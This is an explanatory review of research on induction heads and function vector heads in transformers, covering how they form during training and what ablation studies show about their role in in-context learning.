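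P(*m*) = [exp(κ)/|*V*| + Σ exp(β(*M*)) · *N*(*M*, *m*)] / [exp(κ) + Σ exp(β(*M*)) · *N*(*M*)],  summed over all possible sets *M*

Here *N*(*M*) is the number of earlier positions whose context agrees with the current one in exactly the places in *M*, and *N*(*M*, *m*) is the number of those positions that hold the token *m*. Each place in the context has its own weight, and β(*M*) is the sum of the weights for the places in *M*. |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The terms with κ apply only if the text begins with a special start token. Attention to this token adds the same small amount to the probability of every word, so a word that has never followed the current context still gets some probability.

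Suppose the text now ends in "old dog", the last token has a weight of 3 and the one before it a weight of 1, and there is no start token. Earlier, the text contained "old dog slept", "wet dog barked" and "old cat purred", along with ten other positions whose contexts match neither token.

| Earlier phrase | Places that agree | exp(β(*M*)) | Probability of its last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| old dog slept | both | 54.6 | 0.62 |
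| wet dog barked | last token | 20.1 | 0.23 |
| old cat purred | token before last | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| each of ten others | none | 1 | 0.01 |

If the weights were very large, only "slept" would count, and the circuit would tally what followed exact copies of the whole context. With moderate weights, partial matches also count. The proof is constructive. It uses *k* heads in the first layer, which each copy one of the preceding tokens, and one head in the second layer, which makes the comparisons. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers, including standard ones, and found the attention patterns that the theory predicts.

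In the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, "agree" still means that two tokens are identical. The second-layer head compares each pair of tokens through a matrix that has the place's weight for identical tokens and 0 for all others. Adding a further weight γ for every pair in the same category would change the values in this matrix but not how the circuit works. With a context of one token, an identity weight of 4 and a γ of 2, this gives the attention pattern of the head in the worked example. D'Angelo and colleagues do not take this step, but it shows that the circuit can fall back on a shared category, as another kind of partial match, when it has no exact copy. Their proof does not show that training would produce such a circuit.

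### Matching a category without predicting one

A head can match by category without predicting a category. In the worked example, the head attends from "every" to "dog" and "cat". Suppose, as before, that its output raises each token's logit by 5 times the attention that token receives. "Dog" and "cat" then rise by about 1.9 each. "Ran" and "slept", which have the wrong category, receive a little stray attention and rise by about 0.25. "Puddle" is also a noun, but it receives no attention, so it does not rise at all. The head has attended to the two places where a noun followed a determiner, but it has promoted only those two nouns.

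To promote nouns in general, the output-value matrix would have to copy the attended word's category as well as its identity. Suppose it also raises every token in that category by 2 times the attention. All nouns then rise by about 1.5 and all verbs by about 0.2, so the odds of "puddle" against an unseen verb such as "arrived" rise by a factor of about 3.6. "Dog" and "cat" rise by about 3.4. The head would still pass the test for copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words as units, so the output need not be limited to single tokens.

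Averaging would also help in a long text. The average of a hundred noun vectors loses much of what is specific to each noun and keeps what they share, which is roughly what a model needs to predict "some noun".

Alternatively, a head could retrieve only the category and leave it to later layers to choose the word. The hand-built network of Smolensky and colleagues works this way. One of its tasks is to swap the two parts of a string around a fixed symbol. The prompt shows B C V D E turning into D E V B C, and the network must do the same to F G V J K L, giving J K L V F G. It uses two operations:

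- To continue within a slot, it uses ordinary induction. After writing J, it finds the earlier J and copies the K that followed.
- To start a new slot, it applies induction to the labels. After writing L, it has finished the second slot. In the worked example, the fixed symbol followed the second slot, so it writes V. The first slot came after that, so it now needs the first slot again, and a separate lookup finds that this slot begins with F in the new string.

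For the second operation, copying what followed in the example would wrongly give B. The network gets F because it copies only the label from the example and takes the symbol from elsewhere. It was correct on the first 1,000 items of each of four test sets, including sets with unfamiliar symbols, longer slots or more slots.

For this arrangement to work, the two-head circuit would have to be one step in a longer computation, in which another component supplied a suitable word. In a template with slots, the prompt contains that word, but after "every" in an ordinary sentence, there may be no particular noun to look up, and the choice would depend on everything else the model has learned.

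### What the weights already know

Even a head that promotes nouns in general may add little, because a model trained on English already gives them high probability after determiners. Suppose the weights alone give nouns a total probability of 0.70 after "every", and a category-matching head raises this to 0.80. The loss on a noun would fall by only about 0.13, assuming the relative probabilities of the nouns stay the same. If the prompt followed an unfamiliar rule and the weights gave the right category only 0.05, the same head would raise that to 0.80 and reduce the loss by about 2.8.

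The small transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained show how stored knowledge can make induction unnecessary. Each training sequence followed one of a fixed number of rules, a rule being a table of how often each symbol followed another. When there were few rules, the models used the start of a sequence to identify its rule and then relied on the table stored in their weights. The second layer in these models showed little induction. When there were many rules, the models learned to count how often symbols followed one another within the sequence, using a statistical induction head. Identifying a known rule takes less text than estimating a new one, so a model that can identify the rule has an advantage early in a sequence.

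English grammar resembles the case with few rules, because categories come in much the same order in every text, while names resemble the case with many rules, because each text has its own and no model can store them all. This suggests that ordinary training rewards matching exact names far more than learning the order of categories from the prompt. The comparison is loose, since these models were trained on only ten symbols and real text mixes many kinds of regularity, but it is a reason not to assume that a mechanism will develop just because it sounds useful.

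A model's weights don't specify which nouns a particular text will use, so a category-matching head could help by promoting nouns that have already appeared. In a text about dogs and cats, it would promote "dog" and "cat" after "every", and these are better guesses than "puddle". But a head that promotes all recent words, combined with weights that favour nouns after a determiner, would achieve nearly the same thing more simply, putting "dog" and "cat" ahead of both "puddle" and "ran". Even one-layer models do something similar. For familiar words in ordinary English, category matching may not improve much on this combination.

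The argument for category matching is therefore strongest where the prompt departs from general usage, for example by introducing new words. *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023) explains that syntactic categories allow a child to extend knowledge of a language to novel instances, and a language model could benefit in the same way. In the text "this wug glorps, that blick snarfs, every", exact matching finds no earlier "every". A head that promotes all recent words promotes "glorps" as much as "wug", and the weights don't store which of these invented words are nouns. Category matching would attend to "wug" and "blick" because they came after determiners. Copying the exact tokens is not a problem here, since the model needs those words.

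A local template can make a category likely where English in general does not. In an inventory that reads "green kettle 4, wooden spoon 7, broken lamp", the next item should be a number, although nouns in English are not usually followed by numbers. A head that matched "lamp" to "kettle" and "spoon" would attend to "4" and "7". But the number of lamps may well be 2 or 12, so the head helps only if its output makes numbers in general more likely. A model that has seen many inventories might also recognise the format and draw on its weights, much as the small transformers identified a known rule. Such templates recur throughout training text, so they could lead models either to match categories in context or to store the formats in their weights.

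Matching categories would seem to help most with invented grammars, because the model's weights contain neither the word order of an unknown language nor the categories of its words. But the circuit can only compare categories that an earlier layer has already written into the vectors. For an invented language, an earlier layer would first have to infer those categories from the prompt, by detecting which words appear in similar contexts.

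The experiments by Akyürek and colleagues come close to testing this. A machine with hidden states generated the strings of each artificial language, and its current state determined which symbols could come next. Two positions in the same state therefore allow the same continuations, even if the symbols before them differ. A head that matched positions by state would be doing something very like category matching, with categories the model could learn only from the prompt. The head that Akyürek and colleagues examined appeared to match only exact copies of the last two symbols, whatever the state.

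A large transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a simple count of three-symbol runs than to those of a standard algorithm for inferring hidden states, at distances of 0.21 and 0.31, where 0 means identical. Yet probes could tell from the transformers' internal vectors whether two positions shared a state, and did so better than with other types of network. The vectors therefore contained at least some information about the states, but the head that Akyürek and colleagues inspected still matched exact symbols. These were small models trained only on such strings, and the last two or three symbols may often have been enough to predict the next one, in which case learning anything more abstract would have improved their predictions little.

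## What happens while models train

Checking whether induction heads underlie in-context learning is harder than checking whether they exist. One approach is to track both the heads and in-context learning as a model trains. If the heads are responsible for most in-context learning, the model should become much better at using its prompt when they form, and not before.

Olsson and colleagues made this comparison on 34 transformers, training each only once and saving snapshots during training. Most were small models with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. Six larger ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

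### The phase change

In every model with more than one layer, several things changed within a short period, which Olsson and colleagues called the phase change. They put it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although they also give a range of 1 to 3 billion for the small models. For the large models, this was perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training. Aoyama and colleagues later looked for a law that predicts the exact point.

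During this period, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly, and the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm) to about 0.4. The probability that the models typically gave the correct token at position 500 therefore rose from at most 1.16 times the probability at position 50 to about 1.5 times. Most of the new benefit came from distant context, since predictions had largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text and now kept improving beyond it.

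The training loss also showed a small bump. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly, but here it briefly fell faster again, which happened at no other point in training. Because the loss averages over all kinds of text, a change shows up only if it affects a great many predictions. Learning to add numbers, for example, would affect too few.

One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much from context. This fits the hypothesis, but one-layer models also lack every other mechanism that needs two layers.

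The training schedule probably doesn't explain the change. In the small models, the change partly overlapped with the warm-up, the first 1.5 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still rising. But the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no bump. A second set of small models, trained only on books, changed in the same way. The other models all saw the same text in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 34 fully independent runs would have been.

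### Which predictions change

Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences involved repeated text.

The phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times in the passage and takes up four tokens, ending with "leys". After the phase change, the model predicted "leys" much better, as it would if it were copying from an earlier occurrence. But it became worse at some other predictions. For example, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", where the model now wrongly predicted "Dursley" again.

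The model's mistake on "Potter" is more informative than its success, because an induction head would cause exactly this error, while a general improvement in English probably would not. The error also suggests exact matching and copying. If a head had retrieved only the category of the earlier word, it would have made surnames in general more likely, and "Potter" would have become easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues offered the passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence, but nothing in it suggests that category matching appeared during the phase change.

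### From small models to large ones

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning comes mainly from small models. To extend the conclusion to large models, Olsson and colleagues pointed to similarities across sizes. Models of every size above one layer went through the phase change, had similar token-loss differences before and after it, and formed induction heads. Plots of how each model's predictions changed over training also looked alike, with a sharp turn during the phase change. If large models used a different mechanism, one would expect a visible break between them and the small ones.

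"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence from timing as "medium" and correlational for models of all sizes, and describes the argument from continuity as an analogy. It rates its combined evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, and as medium and correlational for large models.

They also described how the argument could fail. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers. If these mechanisms also form during the phase change, they could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, and the curves would look the same.

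Some of their measurements differ with model size. In the small models without MLPs, the induction heads are in the last layer. In the two largest models, most are in the first half of the network, so many later layers can process their output.

The constant token-loss difference is also weaker evidence of continuity than it seems, because it measures only improvement after the 50th token. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, perhaps both because their weights store more knowledge and because they make better use of a short context. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model can therefore both end up at about 0.4 nats, although the larger one predicts much better throughout.

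### Other explanations for the timing

Timing can rule out some explanations, because a component that forms after an ability appears cannot have produced it. Timing is much less useful for confirming an explanation, since anything else that forms in the same period could also be the cause. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers identify a finished mechanism and then trace it back through saved snapshots of the model, so they can easily overlook other possible causes.

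The spacing of the snapshots also limits how precisely the coincidence can be timed. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues saved a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, so a period of 2.5 billion tokens contains about fifty. For the large models, they had only 14 or 15 in total, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. In most of these models, the relevant snapshots came at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only the middle one falls within the stated period, so two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

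*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports the same difficulty with Pythia, a family of openly released models. Pythia has many saved checkpoints, but they were too far apart to follow induction heads as they formed, so the researchers had to train a new 14-million-parameter model and save it every 100 steps.

Even if induction heads form at exactly the same time as in-context learning improves, the two could share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change might be when a model first learns to combine layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that several kinds of head specialise in the same period, including heads that attend between grammatically related words.

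*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that an induction head can at least develop without such help. The researchers reduced a small transformer's training to 19 changing quantities, three of which make up an induction head. The loss dropped as the head emerged. When they held the other 16 fixed, the head developed in much the same way, and slightly sooner. But an induction head was enough to solve this model's task, so the result doesn't show what else might develop in a model trained on ordinary text.

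*What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares models on text more directly. Some started from the weights of a "donor" model already trained on other data, while a baseline started from scratch. With an English donor, the new model formed induction heads before the baseline did. Its advantage in perplexity peaked at about 30 per cent while it alone had the heads, and mostly disappeared as the baseline formed its own. One would expect this if the heads mattered, but other things that models learn early can also produce a temporary lead. A donor trained on an artificial language of matching brackets gave an advantage that peaked, at about 15 per cent, before any of the models had induction heads.

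A model can improve suddenly without any single head forming suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads developed induction gradually and together produced a sharp change in the model's behaviour.

### What a constant score can hide

After the phase change, the token-loss difference stays at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanism behind it may change. If the loss at token 50 falls from 3.2 to 2.6 as training continues, for example, the loss at token 500 must fall from 2.8 to 2.2 to keep the difference at 0.4. By then the model has already learned the easy patterns, so it may need new mechanisms to gain the same 0.4 from context. They therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the time of the phase change than at the end of training. They could not explain why the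 two losses fall by nearly the same amount.

The heads can also change while the ability remains. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads in three openly released models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In each model, the first induction heads appeared within about 20 billion tokens of training. Xu compared this first group with the induction heads at the end of training. Of all the heads in the two groups, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost almost all of their induction behaviour, but in OLMo the overlap was low only because more heads joined later. The groups contained just a few heads each, and Xu had one training run per model, so the exact proportion means little. The turnover in Pythia and OLMoE still shows that a stable ability can pass from some heads to others.

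### Several circuits in succession

Copying is enough to repeat a passage, but not to solve the task that Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied in *Beyond Induction Heads*. The model sees four items, each followed by a label, and must label a fifth. The examples come from one of three tasks, which pair the same items with different labels. The fifth item is not among the examples, so the model must infer the task and then recall the item's label in that task from its weights.

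A two-layer model with one attention head per layer learned this in three stages:

1. It ignored the examples and guessed a label the item has in one of the tasks. It was right 30 to 40 per cent of the time.
2. The first layer began to attend to the labels in the examples, but not to which item each belonged to. Accuracy rose to about 75 per cent.
3. The first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer attended to the combined pairs. Accuracy reached 100 per cent.

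In the second stage, the model works by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks and eight items, each with its own label within a task. The fifth item is "red" in the first task and "blue" in the second. If "red" appears among the examples, it must belong to a different item, so the examples come from the second task and the answer is "blue". This clue is available in four cases out of seven. If the model guesses in the other three, it will be right 79 per cent of the time overall. Minegishi and colleagues trained models restricted to this circuit, and the models' accuracy closely matched the calculation.

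When there was only one task, the model improved in a single jump, so a single transition may be typical of simple tasks rather than of in-context learning in general. Giving each layer two heads made accuracy rise much more smoothly, but the attention patterns still shifted abruptly. A smooth or flat curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the mechanism has stayed the same. The constant token-loss difference raises the same concern.

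These were very small models trained on an artificial task. The researchers also found the final circuit's two attention patterns in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, in the expected order from early to late layers. But they examined only the finished model, so they could not tell when each pattern formed.

Few-shot accuracy in larger language models also improves over a longer period than the phase change. Yin and Steinhardt tracked this accuracy in seven Pythia models, along with induction heads and function vector heads. The output of a function vector head carries a compact encoding of the task shown in the prompt. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function vector heads, some of which had started as induction heads, appeared at around step 16,000. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same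 order in models with some copied or reused layers.

Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads formed, and it kept rising after their scores had levelled off. Function vector heads formed too late to explain the first gains, and the formation of induction heads does not explain the later gains unless other parts of the model were learning to use those heads better.

More abstract forms of retrieval may develop later still. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Both could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint, which came after 21 billion tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger. The smaller model did not learn to withhold a label when none had been repeated until somewhere between 315 and 839 billion tokens. Both models learned to find a label by the item's class last.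 A class of items need not be a syntactic category, but if category matching develops on a similar schedule, the phase change happens far too early to be evidence for it.

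## What happens when induction heads are removed

Ablation is a more direct test than observing training, which cannot show whether a finished model relies on its induction heads. Researchers remove part of a trained model and measure what it can no longer do. If induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, removing them should destroy most of it, and removing the same number of other heads should do much less harm. Researchers have run this test on models as small as a few layers and as large as 20 billion parameters. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

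### Ways of removing a head

Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and researchers remove a head by replacing that vector. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over some reference text, and resample ablation with the head's output on an unrelated text.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but it can cause damage unrelated to the head's function. Suppose a head's output in some direction always lies between 2.8 and 3.2. Only the variation carries information about the text, and later layers have adapted to a value of about 3. Setting the output to zero removes the information but also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, about 3, so it removes only the variation. Its effect depends on the text used to compute that average. An average over few-shot prompts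 preserves whatever the head contributes to every such prompt, while an average over ordinary prose may not.

Olsson and colleagues mainly used a variant of zero ablation that preserves attention patterns. They ran the model once and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again on the same text with one head's output set to zero, and forced every head to attend where it had the first time. This removes the content that the ablated head passes on but keeps its influence on where later heads attend.

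The choice of ablation method matters a lot for the two-head induction circuit. If researchers remove the previous-token head and let attention patterns change, the induction head can no longer find its match. Pattern-preserving ablation keeps the original attention patterns, so the induction head still attends to the right token, and the previous-token head can look unimportant even though the circuit needs it.

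### Backups and self-repair

A model may lose little when researchers remove an important head, because another head can do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines this in the smallest GPT-2, where earlier work had identified three heads that copy a person's name and eight that serve as backups. When the researchers scored heads by removing them one at a time, a backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. When they scored heads by how much more important each became after they removed the three main heads, the figure rose to 94 per cent.

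Induction heads have backups too, so removing a few of them doesn't guarantee that a model loses induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears, which is the ability that defines induction heads. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced this gain by between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent, depending on the model. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads. In Pythia 2.8B, removing a cluster of 443 heads in which induction heads were concentrated reduced the gain by 97 per cent, while removing 443 of the other heads reduced it by only 3 per cent.

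Later components can also change their behavior after a removal, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer was removed, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly raised the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

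Some of this repair requires no backup at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it larger. For a head in the last layer, with nothing but this division after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · (original logit) + (*S*/*S*′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

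where *S*′ is the new divisor. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect might account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation for part of this apparent compensation. Some heads that seem to compensate were already counteracting the removed heads in the intact model. After the ablation they have less to counteract, so their effect shrinks, which looks like a repair. For all these reasons, a small loss after an ablation is weak evidence that the model wasn't using a head, while a large loss is better evidence that it was, provided that removing comparable heads does less damage.

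### Small models

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads one at a time at 200 points in the training of each of twelve small models, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. They measured the effect on the token-loss difference across 10,000 texts.

In the models without MLPs, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablation is also easiest to interpret in these models because, with the attention patterns fixed, the logits are nearly a sum of contributions from the heads and the current token's embedding. The embedding contains nothing about earlier text, so any benefit from context has to come through the heads.

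Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest this happens because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from an earlier occurrence in the text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier occurrence becomes more useful, and the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens. A model's in-context learning score can therefore rise even as its predictions get worse.

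In models with MLPs, the heads' contributions no longer simply add up. An MLP might combine the outputs of two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing one has little effect. Or removing a head might disrupt an MLP that was merely tuned to that head's typical output. Olsson and colleagues still considered it well established that induction heads contributed to in-context learning in these models, but called the evidence that they were the main mechanism only suggestive. There were also exceptions, such as an induction head in the six-layer model with MLPs whose removal had the opposite effect to the usual one.

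"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its six larger models because the computation required grows faster than model size. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes longer.

### Two larger models and few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. They removed the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads and about 23 or 69 of InternLM's 2,304. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, here taken over ordinary sentences. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

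Half of the tasks used patterns the models were unlikely to have learned in training. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo" and a random sequence such as "Z E W F" has the label "Bar". In the word-pair tasks, a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". The two-label version never included examples that reused a word from the question, so the model could not answer by finding the same word and copying its label. Without examples, both models scored at about chance.

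The table gives accuracy in per cent. Chance is 50 for two labels and 25 for four.

| Task | Model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, 10 examples | Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| | InternLM | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
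| | InternLM | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| | InternLM | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing high-scoring heads hurt performance more than removing random ones, but the size of the difference varied widely. Removing 3 per cent of the high-scoring heads reduced Llama to chance on repetition but lowered InternLM's score by only about 7 points on word pairs with two labels.

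Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective. The models had some ability at these tasks without examples, so the researchers measured how much accuracy improved when the prompt contained ten. On subjectivity, removing the highest-scoring 1 per cent of Llama's heads cut this improvement by 64 per cent, while removing random heads cut it by 12 per cent. On sentiment, removing the highest-scoring heads cut the improvement by 113 per cent, meaning that Llama did worse with examples than without. In most tasks, the ablation reduced accuracy more when the prompt contained examples than when it did not, so it did not merely damage the model's general ability. Llama's detection of hate speech was one exception.

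*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one high-scoring head had little effect on the model's pattern recognition, but removing more than three effectively disabled it.

These experiments show that few-shot accuracy depends on heads with high prefix-matching scores, but not that it depends on the copying those heads do.

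### Function vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified a different group of heads by their effect on few-shot tasks. Take the task of giving opposites. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on proper prompts, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", so that the examples no longer show the task. The model becomes less likely to answer "late".
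3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from the proper prompts.

The head's function vector score is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer:

score = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

If the probability of "late" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the score for that prompt is 0.06. The head's overall score is the average over many prompts and tasks. The examples in the shuffled prompt do not reveal the task, so the average output of a head with a high score must contain information about the task.

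Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 448 heads, to make what they call a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream in prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never gave the opposite of x without the vector, but did so 68 per cent of the time with it.

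An induction head copies a token from the prompt. A function vector head can instead pass later layers a representation of the task, which they can use to produce an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. This makes function vector heads better suited to abstractive tasks.

Function vector heads and induction heads are still easy to confuse. At the last token of a few-shot prompt, function vector heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples. An induction head at the last colon would attend to the same places, because the answers followed the earlier colons. Todd and colleagues noticed the resemblance, but found that not all of their function vector heads behaved like induction heads on other repeated text.

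### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in twelve models, ranging from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to Pythia and Llama 2 models with about seven billion. Their induction score is the standard prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 random sequences. They computed the function vector score using Todd and colleagues' method, with 100 prompts per task. They tested the ablations on different tasks from those used to choose the heads, because using the same tasks would have given the function vector heads an unfair advantage.

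Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function vector score in twelve models. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, a 5 to 15 per cent overlap would be one to three heads out of twenty. The scores were still related. A typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector score. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

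Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads, mostly by mean ablation, and measured few-shot accuracy. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy most, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. These results partly agree with Crosbie and Shutova's. But as Yin and Steinhardt removed more heads, the sets of induction heads and function vector heads overlapped more, so the damage from removing "induction heads" could have come from the loss of function vector heads.

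Yin and Steinhardt introduced ablation with exclusion to separate the effects of induction heads from those of function vector heads. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2 per cent of function vector heads and removed the next induction heads on the list instead. When they removed function vector heads, they kept the top 2 per cent of induction heads.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still caused a large drop. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference grew with model size. Zero ablation and replacing a head's output with another head's led to the same general conclusion, so it doesn't seem to depend on the method of removal.

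The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads.

Exclusion leaves every head that scores highly on both tests intact, so the experiment cannot show which of the two abilities those heads use. It shows that heads with a high induction score but not a high function vector score contribute little to these tasks. Induction may still matter in the heads that score highly on both.

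### From induction head to function vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Many of the final function vector heads had strong induction scores early in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

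There are two possible explanations for why some heads' induction scores fall as they become function vector heads. Induction may be a stepping stone that makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn, after which the head largely abandons it. Or the heads may still use induction but divide their attention between it and something else, which lowers the score. The ablations count against the second explanation, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still greatly damaged in-context learning. The first doesn't explain why some function vector heads never showed much induction during training.

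If induction helps a model develop other mechanisms, the finished model could do without heads it needed earlier in training. Ablating heads in the finished model cannot rule this out, so Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training. Later researchers have trained models with copying suppressed.

### How much the choice of measure explains

The choice of measure explains much of the conflict between the results of Olsson et al. and those of Yin and Steinhardt. The token-loss difference measures only how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. If removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both positions, the model is much worse but the difference is unchanged. If removing another group raises the loss by 0.05 at token 50 and 0.25 at token 500, the difference falls by 0.2, even though the loss rises less at both positions than it did for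 the first group.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* shows that something like this happens in practice. The researchers repeated the ablations with exclusion on models of up to three billion parameters and found the same split between the two measures. They also plotted the damage at each position in a text after removing 9 per cent of the heads. The damage from removing function vector heads soon levelled off, while that from removing induction heads kept growing. In the standard model with three billion parameters, removing function vector heads still did more damage even late in the text, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

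Induction heads can therefore account for much of a model's improvement over the course of a long text, even if other heads help it more overall. This is consistent with exact copying, since a longer text contains more to copy.

The importance of induction heads also varied with how the researchers built the model. Some models grew during training by copying layers, and others used the same layers several times. When larger shares of induction heads were removed, these models lost more few-shot accuracy than the standard one. In all three designs, function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. Each design was trained only once at each size, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they are a reason not to expect one ratio to hold for all transformers.

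Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, as did Crosbie and Shutova, so the choice of measure cannot explain why their results differ. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference to earlier researchers removing some function vector heads along with the induction heads. This is plausible, because removing only a few function vector heads might be enough to lower accuracy, but Crosbie and Shutova did not compute function vector scores. In the seven models where the two kinds of head do not overlap, excluding function vector heads from the removal makes no difference until researchers remove more than 2 per cent of the heads. If Llama-3-8B were like those models, overlap could not explain why removing 1 per cent did so much harm.

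The tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt used 45 tasks for scoring or testing heads and classify 32 of them as abstractive, including translation and naming a country's capital. In most of these, the answer comes from the model's weights once the model has identified the task. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the answer is always an arbitrary label, such as "Foo", that the model has to retrieve from the prompt. Induction heads are well suited to that. Running these pattern tasks with exclusion would show whether the important heads are induction heads, function vector heads or both.

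Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered less for few-shot accuracy in larger models. InternLM, which has 20 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these tests of removing induction heads, lost less accuracy than Llama on most tasks, but it still fell from 77 to 41 per cent on word pairs with four labels. Crosbie and Shutova also describe a 2023 study in which Bansal and colleagues could remove up to 70 per cent of the attention heads in a 66-billion-parameter model with little loss of performance. The heads that mattered overlapped somewhat with those that scored highly for prefix matching, but Bansal and colleagues did not remove induction heads as a group.

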